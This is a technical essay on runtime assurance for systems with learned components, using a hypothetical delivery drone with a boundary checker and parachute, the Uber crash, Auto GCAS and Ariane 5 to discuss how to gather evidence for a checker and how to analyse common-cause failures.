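Two components that can both operate the brakes may interfere with each other, and an easy solution is to turn one off. Uber's self-driving test cars were Volvos with their own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its software was driving, to avoid conflict between the two systems. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. With Volvo's system off, the only backup to Uber's software was the operator behind the wheel, and the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report found that she was distracted by her phone.

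Disabling Volvo's system removed a second chance to brake, though that system might not have saved Herzberg. The developers could instead have given the two systems a rule for which command takes priority. The monitor and switch in F3269-21 apply such a rule. If both systems can brake and neither can cancel the other's braking, the car will sometimes stop needlessly, and the developers have to make those stops rarer without removing the backup.

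One way to do this is to let the components share information. Safety engineers usually forbid a checker to use outputs from an unverified learned component, because the component's errors could spread to the checker. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rule is stricter than necessary. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a verified checker uses lidar, a laser sensor, to look for obstacles that the learned software has missed. That checker can only stop the car completely, and it may do so for an obstacle in the next lane.

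Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication. When the learned software proposes an action that breaks a safety constraint, the checker sends back the constraint and requests another proposal. If the new proposal passes the check, the car carries it out; otherwise, the checker applies its own safe action. This part of the design is a gate. Its safety proof assumes that the checker never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available. The proof does not depend on what the learned software proposes.

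Sending information from the learned software to the checker is riskier. Bansal and colleagues chart how faults can spread through the system, and they let the checker use a learned function only if faults can't spread from either that function or the one being checked to the other. Lane detection passes this test because neither it nor obstacle detection depends on the other. The checker can therefore use the detected lanes to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's way. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

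Bansal and colleagues prove that if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, the checker still prevents the failure from making the car unsafe. The protection is weaker if both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault makes the car's final decision unsafe, f₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so without a checker, and f₃ the chance that a lane-detection fault spreads to the checker. When both functions are faulty, the chance of an unsafe decision is:

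- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no checker
- f₁ with the isolated checker
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the cooperating checker

They call the extra risk from cooperation marginal, but its size depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. With invented values of f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the three results are 82%, 10% and 46%, so the cooperating checker would be far worse than the isolated one in this situation.

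How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together, which the independence condition does not limit. The condition rules out a path from one function to the other but allows both to depend on a shared third part. In the simulated car, lane and obstacle detection come from the same learned model and use the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a fault in the model could plausibly spoil both at once. The condition is therefore weaker than the independence an assurance case needs.

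Each design was tested in a driving simulator, with ten runs in each scenario. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned software's actions on a clear road and replaying them with an obstacle present. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned software alone crashed every time, while both checkers stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, and the car finished its route in all 10 runs with the learned software alone, 7 with the cooperating checker and 1 with the isolated checker.

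That software could not accept constraints from the checker, so Bansal and colleagues tested the requests for new proposals in a different simulator. The planner sometimes changed lanes before emergency braking began, which let the car complete its route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has tested both directions of communication together in one car. The main tests used stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. They show that cooperation can prevent many needless stops, but don't test the case where it adds risk.

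For the drone, sending information from the checker to the planner looks worthwhile. When the drone is 205 metres from the boundary, the checker could warn the planner and request a new route. With the drone flying at 20 m/s, the planner would have 5 seconds to turn it before it reached the 105-metre threshold. If the planner returned no new route or a bad one, the parachute would still open at 105 metres, so the guarantee would not depend on the planner's response.

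The engineers might also want the checker to use the planner's learned estimate of the wind, so that it could reduce its 105-metre margin on calm days. Bansal and colleagues' condition rules this out, because the planner uses the same estimate to choose its route. If the estimate were too low, the planner might choose a route too close to the boundary just when the checker had reduced its margin.

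## Producing evidence that the checker works

The drone's checker now carries almost the whole safety requirement, so the company needs direct evidence that it works. A checker can fail because its rule is wrong, because its code departs from the rule, because a sensor misleads it, or because the parachute doesn't open. Evidence on one of these points doesn't cover the others, so the company has eight things to show:

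| What the company must show | How it produces the evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | Hazard analysis, simulation, and trials of the assumptions behind the 105 metres | That nobody overlooked a hazard |
| The code meets the specification | Review, tests with measured coverage, formal proof | That the specification is right and the hardware runs the code properly |
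| The inputs are trustworthy | Comparison of independent sensors, and deliberate sensor faults | That the checks would catch a wrong reading that looks normal |
| The checker detects demands | Staged demands, with the misses counted | Its performance on kinds of demand that the test left out |
| It rarely intervenes needlessly | Ordinary flights, with every alarm recorded | The rate in weather and places that the flights left out |
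| It responds in time | Analysis of the slowest possible case, and measurement | That no untried combination of events is slower |
| The switch works | Tests that cut the motors while the planner demands full power | That no fault has developed since the last inspection |
| The fallback succeeds from every state in which the checker may call it | Analysis of the whole range of states, and drops from the hardest ones | Its performance in states outside the analysis |

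### The rule, the code and the inputs

Some rules are impossible for any checker to enforce, however good its code is. Rushby explains that monitoring can ensure only that something bad does not happen, not that something good eventually happens, because the good thing could always still happen later. Adding a deadline solves this. On the A340 that lost two engines, a monitor could not have enforced "The pumps will eventually move fuel", but it could have checked that they ran at least once an hour. Similarly, "The parachute shall open" becomes testable once engineers add "within 2 seconds".

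Aircraft developers have an established method for producing evidence about code. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aircraft electronics company Collins Aerospace, explains that under DO-178C developers have to show that software implements its requirements and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests have run. Code that no test has run may do something the requirements don't call for. The method suits the boundary checker, whose main job is to compare a distance with 105 metres.

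Tests only sample the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. Cofer describes an aircraft that uses a learned component to steer along runways and taxiways. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the logic that chooses which monitor to trust and the logic that orders the aircraft to slow down or halt, with a proof that both were correct. A similar proof for the drone would show that the checker commands the parachute whenever the measured distance is 105 metres or less, but not that the measured distance is correct.

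Software that otherwise works as designed can fail when its inputs are bad. Rushby describes an incident involving a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplied the aircraft's air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart software was designed on the assumption that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby adds that a monitor could not simply have checked the assumption, because it is not always feasible to tell which component is faulty.

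The drone's engineers should therefore feed the checker bad positions on purpose. A frozen position is a good test because a reading that stops changing 200 metres from the boundary still looks safe while the drone flies on at 20 m/s. The checker can detect this by comparing the position with the measured speed, but only if the two measurements don't come from the same receiver.

### Counting the misses

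If the checker handles 2,995 demands in a row without a miss, the formula for failure-free testing supports a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The fleet makes 2,000 flights a day and the planner errs on 1 in 1,000 of them, which produces two demands a day, so collecting enough demands from normal operation would take about four years. Engineers can finish in two months by staging 50 demands a day.

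Engineers can create a demand on the checker by making the primary system worse. In the Collins demonstration, they deliberately used a poorly trained network. For example, they trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This method produces errors when a test needs them, but a badly trained network may make cruder errors than the well-trained one that will enter service.

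The difference can ruin the test. Suppose that 90% of the drone's real demands are easy, and the checker misses 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 10% occur near tall buildings that reflect satellite signals, and there it misses 1 in 50. Its overall failure probability is

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.00209

or about 1 in 480, twice what the company can allow. If the staged demands have the same mix, this checker has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 2,995 of them without a miss. If only 1% of them are near tall buildings, it has a 41% chance. The company would then have a clean test record for a checker that isn't good enough.

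Engineers can record the planner's real errors during trial flights and stage demands with the same mix of errors. But two months of flying by the whole fleet would yield only about 120 errors, so engineers would still know little about the rarer kinds. It is safer to add more demands of every kind that looks difficult. The conditions that make the planner err may also be hard for the checker, and a test that stages the errors separately from those conditions would miss this.

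Each demand also has to run all the way to an open parachute. By the same formula, 100 successful drops of real parachutes support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 3%, or 1 in 34. Running 2,995 demands in a simulator as well would be much cheaper than dropping 2,995 parachutes, but it wouldn't lower that bound, because the simulator results contain no information about parachutes.

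### Why needless interventions are dangerous

A wider margin or a more sensitive alarm usually makes a checker miss fewer demands but raise more false alarms, and every false alarm causes a needless descent. In the extreme case, a checker that opened the parachute on every flight would never miss a demand, but it would cause a needless descent on every safe flight.

Suppose that a drone that leaves the area injures someone 1 time in 100, and a parachute descent inside the area does so 1 time in 2,000. The planner's errors would take 1,000 drones out of the area in every million flights. With the checker, about 999 of these come down by parachute and one gets away. The expected injuries per million flights are then:

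| Needless descents | From drones that leave | From needed descents | From needless descents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 flight in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 1 flight in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 1 flight in 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.51 |
| 1 flight in 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.51 |

If the checker triggers 1 needless descent in 50 flights, it injures more people than it protects. Every version with a checker still meets the regulator's target of 1 flight in 1,000,000 leaving the area, because that target does not count false alarms. The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim about false alarms.

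Evidence for that claim has to come from ordinary flights, because the checker is supposed to raise the alarm in staged demands. The company can fly the checker with the parachute disconnected and record when the checker would have opened it. About 30,000 flights without a false alarm would support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 flights at 95% confidence, and the fleet could fly these in 15 days.

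That rate is hard to meet because the checker makes many decisions on each flight. If it checks the position ten times a second for ten minutes, it makes 6,000 checks. Keeping false alarms to 1 flight in 10,000 then means no more than about 1 false alarm in 60 million checks, if the errors are independent. Designers often require several bad readings in a row before an alarm, but waiting for them uses up part of the 2 seconds allowed for detection and parachute opening.

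A milder first response also reduces unnecessary stops. The Collins aircraft can slow down on the runway before it halts, which shortens the stopping distance and gives both the learned component and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

### Acting in time and from any state

The 2-second limit applies to the slowest response, so a good average is not enough. A checker that usually takes 1.5 seconds but takes 3 seconds on 1 demand in 200 would miss its timing requirement five times as often as the whole checker is allowed to fail. In the extra second, the drone, flying at 20 m/s, would travel 20 metres beyond the distance in the calculation. Engineers therefore work out the longest path through the software and measure the response when the processor is at its busiest.

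The motor cut-off and the parachute have a different weakness. They sit unused on most flights, so a fault in them can remain hidden, and tests with fresh parachutes would not reveal it. If a hidden fault develops on 1 day in 10,000 and the company inspects the equipment every 30 days, a fault will go unnoticed for 15 days on average. The chance that the equipment is broken on a given day is then about 15 in 10,000, or 0.15%, which alone exceeds the 0.1% allowed for the whole checker. Weekly inspections would reduce it to 0.035%.

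The parachute must also work from every state in which the checker may deploy it. Ten values each for height, speed, bank angle and rate of spin give 10,000 combinations, which is too many to test with real drops. Engineers can use a model of the descent to cover the whole range, then make real drops from the states that are hardest in the model. Drops from level flight would be too easy, because a drone that needs its parachute may already be tumbling. If the model leaves out how a spinning drone tangles the parachute lines, only a real drop with spin is likely to reveal the omission.

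### A guarantee that holds whatever the planner does

The company wants to keep using the checker's evidence each time it retrains the planner. Wan and colleagues work out when this is legitimate. Their result is about a gate, so suppose the company adds one that tests every new route before the drone flies it.

The gate's test relies on noisy measurements and wrongly admits 5% of bad routes. That figure is correct for one route. But when the gate rejects a route, the planner proposes another, and it keeps going until one passes. If every proposal is bad and the errors are independent, the chance that the gate admits at least one of k routes is

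1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

The chance that the checker accepts a bad route at least once is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, because many planners retry by design, and each retry is another chance for a bad route to be accepted because of noise.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If the same noise affects every test equally, a bad route that fails once will fail every time, and the chance stays at 5%. If the errors never coincide, the chances add up to 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. An engineer who has measured only the 5% can't tell which case applies.

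Wan and colleagues solve the problem by certifying a set of permitted actions, which the gate calculates before it considers any proposal. They call a gate "setwise sound" if the chance that this set contains even one non-viable action is within its limit. Retrying then gives the planner no advantage, because if every action in the set is viable, the gate will admit only viable actions however many proposals the planner makes. They also prove that no weaker condition can limit the chance of admitting a non-viable action for every possible planner.

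For the drone, the gate could first establish with 99.9% confidence that the wind is at most 8 m/s. It would then permit only routes that leave enough room for the parachute in every wind up to 8 m/s. All the permitted routes depend on the same estimate, so if it is right, they are all safe in this respect. Checking a route against the limit is arithmetic and adds no statistical error.

The confidence has to apply to the whole estimate at once. If the estimate includes 13 quantities, each with its own 95% range and independent errors, all 13 ranges are right only 51% of the time. Risk also builds up over a flight. Wan and colleagues bound the chance of a violation by the sum of the risks at each decision, plus the risk that the design-time argument is wrong. With ten decisions on a flight, each would need a risk of about 1 in 10 million to keep their sum to 1 in a million, before adding the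 design-time risk.

All of this fails if the planner can bypass the gate. The no-bypass condition requires every executed action to be either in the permitted set or the fallback. The planner may not enlarge that set, but it can safely suggest a smaller one. A rule that skipped the check when the planner reported high confidence would break the condition, because a planner that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

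The evidence for this condition comes mostly from inspecting the design. Engineers trace every path by which a command can reach the motors, including maintenance ports and remote updates, and then try to send a forbidden command along each one. If a path were missing from the drawings, they would neither trace nor test it.

Under these conditions, a worse planner causes more rejections and more use of the fallback, but the limit on risk stays the same. The drone's one-in-a-million figure is different because it also depends on the planner's error rate. Guaranteeing that figure with any planner would require a checker that fails no more than once in a million demands.

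### When the checker is itself learned

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and a safety backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can do so for checking the aircraft's position. But the practical way to check whether a camera image resembles the ones the planner trained on is often another learned component, called a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The Collins design includes a monitor of this kind, but only to help the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. Monitors that use conventional algorithms still measure the aircraft's position.

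Much of the usual evidence is unavailable for a learned checker. Reviewers can't read its rule, and code coverage reveals little because the checker's behaviour depends on parameters set in training. The case then relies on rates measured on test data, which may not hold for other inputs. A detector that flags 99% of the foggy and snowy images in its test may still accept an image full of smoke. Engineers can't test every kind of unfamiliar input because they can include only the kinds they think of.

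Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much an overall rate can conceal. They trained a network to find people and vehicles in road images and tested it on 10,000 images from the same collection. It is an ordinary detector rather than a checker, but a checker built on it would inherit its weaknesses. These are the results for people:

| Conditions | People in the images | Found | Share found |
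|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The test included so many people that the overall 65% is precise, but only for that mix of conditions. If half the people a vehicle met were in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn or dusk, the same rates would give about 44%. The rate in fog is also uncertain. Its 95% range is roughly 8% to 45% if the 22 people are treated as independent, but people in the same image are not really independent.

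Herd and colleagues estimate each combination of conditions separately, record the uncertainty of each estimate, and weight the estimates by how often the conditions occur. Their overall figure for people is still 65%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the simple pooled figure. An engineer can see from the separate estimates that fog needs more testing, or that the system should not operate in it. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each condition, and it needs correct labels. When the researchers wrongly assigned clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose. The drone's engineers could apply the same method to the demands near tall buildings.

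Developers can also use learning to set the limits for a conventional check, which reviewers can at least read. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. A program learns from simulation records which combinations of light, fog, sun angle, speed and rain belong to the operating domain. Someone should read the resulting rules because they can conflict. In the paper's example, for one combination of light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another accepts speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 cm of rain falls in an hour. Both rules apply to a car at 60 km/h in light rain, but they disagree on whether it is inside the operating domain.

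### A checker with a service record

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Often the pilot has lost consciousness in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. The primary system here is the pilot, but the checker does the same job as the drone's checker.

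On the F-16, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* describes how the system measures the aircraft's state, scans the terrain ahead, predicts the available escape manoeuvres and allows for the uncertainty in each prediction. It also checks the integrity of its data before it acts. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system responds at the last instant, rolling the aircraft until its wings are level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

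*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' aims in order of priority as do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't prevent a crash when it is off. Earlier systems only warned the pilot. They were prone to false alarms and couldn't help a pilot who was unconscious.

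To limit nuisance activations, the developers measured when pilots consider a recovery a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers expressed the results as time before impact, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. This gave them a window in which an automatic recovery has to begin, from the point when a pilot would no longer call it a nuisance to the point when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. They called the length of this window the "nuisance budget".

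A demonstration project in 2010 included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recoveries and height margins to protect against more crashes with fewer nuisance activations. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively. That would increase the number of demands on the checker, so more aircraft would crash even if it worked as well as before.

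The rule "do no harm" affects what happens when the data look wrong. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system inhibits itself if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery based on false data could fly the aircraft into the ground. This is reasonable with a pilot on board, because the pilot is usually flying safely. The drone company can't simply copy it, because if its checker switches itself off when the position data look wrong, the drone continues under a planner that nobody has shown to be safe.

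In April 2022, The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* reported that the system was credited with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, with the F-22 figure coming from the Air Force Safety Center. This appears to be the latest official count, but the F-22 figure is disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, accepts only one of the three. In one of the other two, the pilot recovered the aircraft manually after the system sounded an alert. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have continued down without the alert. Counting saves therefore requires judging what would have happened without the system.

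The record is good evidence that the system can save aircraft in real service, and no staged test can provide that evidence. It is much weaker as a measure of reliability, because a count of saves leaves out the demands that the system missed. Even if the system had missed none, 15 successes would establish only that its failure probability is below about 18%, at 95% confidence. Lyons and colleagues report that the developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. To establish a failure probability of 2% or less with the same confidence from service alone, the Air Force would need 149 demands without a miss.

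Civil regulators would also need evidence about nuisance activations. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a route to approval for small private aeroplanes in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored. They want regulators to make sure that unsafe behaviour is very unlikely and nuisance activations are limited. Their experimental version had few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. Even with none, 53 flights would support only a claim that nuisance activations occur on fewer than about 1 flight in 18, so an applicant would have to fly many more.

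## Arguing that the two components do not share causes of failure

The drone's one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying the planner's 1 in 1,000 by the checker's 1 in 1,000. The multiplication is wrong if one cause can defeat both on the same flight. Suppose the checker is out of action on 1 flight in 1,000, and in 5% of those cases the same cause also makes the planner fly across the boundary. A false satellite position could do both. The chance that a drone leaves the area is then at least

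0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 5 flights in 100,000, which is fifty times the target. The other 95% of the checker's failures coincide with a planner error only by chance, and this adds less than 1 in a million. Making those failures ten times rarer would reduce the total by less than 2%.

On these figures the checker misses about 1 in 20 of the planner's real errors, although it is out of action on only 1 flight in 1,000. Testing the checker with staged errors would not reveal this unless the engineers also staged the shared cause.

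Chance coincidences already use up the whole target, so the company has to improve something before it can tolerate any shared cause. If it halves the checker's failure rate to 1 in 2,000, coincidences use up half the target. The company then has to argue that shared causes take at most 1 flight in 2,000,000 out of the area.

### Interference and common causes

Two components are not independent if the failure of one can make the other fail, or if a single cause can make both fail. The certification company exida explains that ISO 26262, the car safety standard, calls the first a cascading failure and the second a common cause failure. For example, a cascading failure occurs if the planner overwrites the memory that holds the checker's boundary, and a common cause failure occurs if lightning disables both computers.

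"Freedom from interference" means that no cascading failure between the elements violates a safety goal. "Independence" also requires that no common cause failure violates a safety goal. Two components on separate computers may be free from interference but not independent, because they read the same wrong map. Both properties allow cascades that are harmless. For example, if the planner floods a data link, and the checker loses its position data and opens the parachute, the drone still comes down inside the area.

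*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) lists four routes for interference between programs that share an aircraft's computers: shared hardware such as processors and timers, vulnerability to access from outside, shared data, and the ways the hardware fails. Interference can also travel along an intended connection, so an engineer who looks only for unintended ones would miss it. For example, a failed computer may "babble", sending so many messages over a shared data bus that the others can't communicate.

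NEN's *EN 50129:2018* (2018), the Dutch edition of the European standard for railway signalling, sorts these influences by whether they start inside or outside the system, and whether they are physical or functional, meaning carried by information. On the drone, heat from the planner's processor would be a physical internal influence on the checker, and corrupt data from the planner would be a functional internal one. Radio interference would be physical and external, and a false satellite signal would be functional and external.

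Engineers understand physical separation well, but errors carried by data are harder to contain. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calls for no shared memory, only one-way communication, and checks on all data from other systems. Preckshot also doubts claims that an operating system can keep two programs apart on one computer, because those claims depend on the operating system being reliable. Kelly is more willing to accept a shared computer if hardware keeps each program out of the other's memory.

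The drone company can avoid this dispute by giving the checker its own computer. The checker may still warn the planner 205 metres from the boundary, which is 100 metres before it has to open the parachute. It should not wait for a reply, because a planner that never replied could stall the checker.

### The analysis step by step

In a dependent failure analysis, engineers list everything the two components share and ask how each item could defeat both. They then add a defence and record what remains. For the drone, the table might begin like this:

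| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts the planner's route and shuts down the checker | Separate battery for the checker and parachute | A fire that reaches both batteries |
| Processor | Overheating makes both programs miscalculate | Separate processors of different designs | Heat that affects both processors |
| Memory | One memory fault corrupts the route and the stored boundary | Separate memory | The same fault in both memory chips |
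| Clock | A wrong time makes old positions look current | Separate clocks | Both clocks take their time from satellites |
| Sensors | A false satellite position misleads both | A different source of position for the checker | Depends on the source |
| Data | The map shows the boundary in the wrong place | A separate survey for the checker | An error in the official record behind both surveys |
| Specification | Both teams assume a top speed of 20 m/s, but the drone can reach 25 m/s | Separate review and flight trials | A condition that nobody imagined |
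| Tools | One compiler mistranslates the same calculation in both programs | Different compilers | Faults in libraries that both compilers use |
| Suppliers | Both circuit boards contain the same faulty chip | Tracing parts to their original maker | Parts whose origin a supplier doesn't disclose |
| People | One engineer makes the same mistake in both programs | Separate teams and managers | Shared training and habits |
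| Maintenance | A technician enters the same wrong setting in both | Different technicians, and a check after each job | An error in the instructions they all follow |
| Environment | A powerful radio transmitter disrupts both computers | Shielding, distance and testing | Interference stronger than in the tests |

Specification, tools and people don't appear on a wiring diagram, so their rows are easy to omit. When a project divides a requirement between two functions, a mistake in the hazard analysis before the division, or in the final validation after the functions are recombined, can affect both functions, however separate their teams are. EN 50129 therefore requires the rigour of the original, undivided requirement in those phases.

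Components from different suppliers can still contain the same part. Preckshot points out that many computer designs use the same chips, and that two suppliers may even relabel and sell the same circuit board. Ruling out shared parts therefore means asking each supplier where its parts come from, since a purchasing record with two company names on it isn't enough.

*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, an article from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists rigorous development as a way to prevent a shared fault and "data diversity" as a way for the system to survive one. With data diversity, the two programs receive the same information in different forms, so a value that triggers a fault in one may not trigger it in the other. For example, the drone's planner could work in latitude and longitude while the checker worked in metres from the depot.

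A defence can also create a new shared cause of failure. If the engineers connect the two clocks to compare them, a short circuit in that connection could stop both. They have to repeat the analysis after adding each defence. Any shared cause that remains at the end goes into the assurance case as a defeater, with a reason for accepting it.

### Replacing the shared satellite position

The sensor row matters most because the planner and the checker both rely on satellite positioning. Signals reflected from a tall building could make both position estimates wrong by 200 metres. Preckshot describes this kind of failure in reactors, where a faulty shared sensor can both make the control system cause an emergency and stop the protection system from responding.

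The company considers three alternatives for the checker: a second satellite receiver, inertial navigation, and a ground radar that tracks the drone and can command the parachute to open.

| Cause of the failure | Second satellite receiver | Inertial navigation | Ground radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's receiver breaks | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| The receiver's software has a bug | Protects if its software is different | Protects | Protects |
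| Buildings reflect satellite signals | Little protection | Protects | Protects where the radar has a clear view |
| Someone jams or imitates the signals | Little protection | Protects | Protects if the radar's link to the drone is safe |
| The boundary on the map is wrong | No protection | No protection | Protects if the radar station uses a separate survey |

A second receiver is cheap, but it mostly protects against a breakdown of the first. Inertial navigation needs no outside signal because it adds up the drone's measured accelerations and turns from a known starting point, but its error grows during the flight. If the error can reach 50 metres, the checker's warning distance rises from 105 to 150 metres, and the usable part of the square site falls from 62% to 49%. Many small inertial units also use satellite positions to correct their error, which would bring back the shared cause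 of failure.

The radar measures position by a different physical principle and has its own power. If it adds 1 second to the reaction time, the warning distance becomes 125 metres, which leaves 56% of the site for flying. A lost radio link could leave the drone unprotected, so the station sends a continuous "safe to fly" signal and the checker opens the parachute if the signal stops. Jamming the link then causes a needless descent instead of an escape. In this example the company chooses the radar, and the engineers have to make sure that the station doesn't set its clock from the satellites.

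### Why an identical backup failed on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference systems, the units that measure the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active and the other was a running backup. Their hardware and software were identical, according to the official inquiry's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

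On Ariane 5, the active and backup inertial reference units each converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a number format with a smaller range. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded that range. The software treated this as an error and shut the unit down. When the main computer tried to switch to the backup, the backup had already shut down for the same reason during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

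The calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the project kept it because it had worked well on Ariane 4. Engineers found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the computer, reasoning that those values could not grow too large. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units, so they didn't reveal the error.

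Shutting down a unit after an error is sensible if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably healthy. Lions traces this shutdown design to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. Both units were healthy when their software turned them off. The inquiry held that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show that it is correct.

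A dependent failure analysis would have included a row for the identical software, and asking "What if both units receive a value they can't handle?" would have exposed the danger. Different software in the backup might have helped, but a second team working from the same requirements would not have been given the Ariane 5 trajectory either and could have made the same mistake. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists more direct defences, such as switching off the calculation after lift-off and requiring every sensor to keep sending its best available data.

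### The beta factor

Engineers can quantify shared failures in hardware. IEC 61508 includes a method based on the beta factor, the fraction of a unit's dangerous failures that also affect its duplicate. Engineers score the design against a checklist of factors such as separation, diversity and maintenance, then use the score to find the beta factor, typically between about 0.5% and 10%.

Common-cause failures can dominate the result even when beta, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from shared causes, is small. EN 50129 gives an example of two identical units that each fail once every 10,000 hours, in a system that detects a failure and reaches a safe state within an hour. If common causes are negligible, dangerous double failures occur at a rate of 2 per 100 million hours. With a beta of 5%, common causes alone would produce 500 per 100 million hours, which is 250 times as many.

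IEC 61508 limits this method to hardware, because it estimates the rate of shared failures as a fraction of the rate of random hardware failures. Design errors have no such rate. For the error on Ariane 5, the true beta was 100%, because both units ran identical software on nearly identical inputs, so both were bound to stop. Unlike those units, the planner and checker are not duplicates. The company could use a beta factor for two identical power supplies, but it couldn't justify the 5% in the drone calculation by scoring the planner and checker on this checklist. EN 50129 states that quantifying failures from design errors isn't feasible, and relies on rigorous development to control them.

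### How four industries look for shared causes

When car makers divide a requirement between elements, they analyse those elements for dependent failures. Part 9 of ISO 26262 has a clause on this analysis, with an annex that helps engineers identify such failures, and another clause on elements of different grades that coexist in a system. ISO has marked this edition for revision. The analysis concentrates on faults, but a learned system can also go wrong when nothing is broken, for example when low sun dazzles a working camera. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sari and Reuss, 2019) therefore proposes extending the analysis to such shortcomings. The drone needs this extension because a satellite receiver near a tall building may have no fault and still give a position that is wrong by 200 metres.

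Aircraft engineers start from the fault tree. ARP4761A, the aviation industry's guidance on safety assessment, includes a common mode analysis, in which engineers find each place where the tree requires two or more failures to occur together and check that those failures are independent. They use checklists of possible shared causes in design, manufacture, installation, maintenance and environment. Related analyses cover equipment installed in the same part of the aircraft, and outside events such as fire or a burst tyre. Starting from the tree lets the engineers examine exactly the assumptions on which the calculated risk depends, but they may not examine a failure that the tree omits.

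In Preckshot's method for nuclear plants, engineers divide the system into blocks, such as computers, whose internal failures will not spread. They then assume that a block and all identical blocks fail together in the most harmful credible way, and work out whether the plant would stay safe. If it would not, they look for a different means of protection. They do not estimate how likely the shared failure is. Applying this method to the drone's original design takes one step: if satellite positioning gives both components the worst credible false position, the drone leaves the area.

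To judge whether two blocks are different enough to escape a shared failure, Preckshot compares them in six categories, each with its options ranked by strength:

| Category | A strong difference | A weak difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital technology | Another arrangement of the same components |
| Equipment | Different makers with fundamentally different designs | Two versions of one design |
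| Function | Control rods and a chemical that absorbs neutrons | A slower response to the same condition |
| People | Different companies | Different testers |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux | The same quantity from another set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and logic | Different programming languages |

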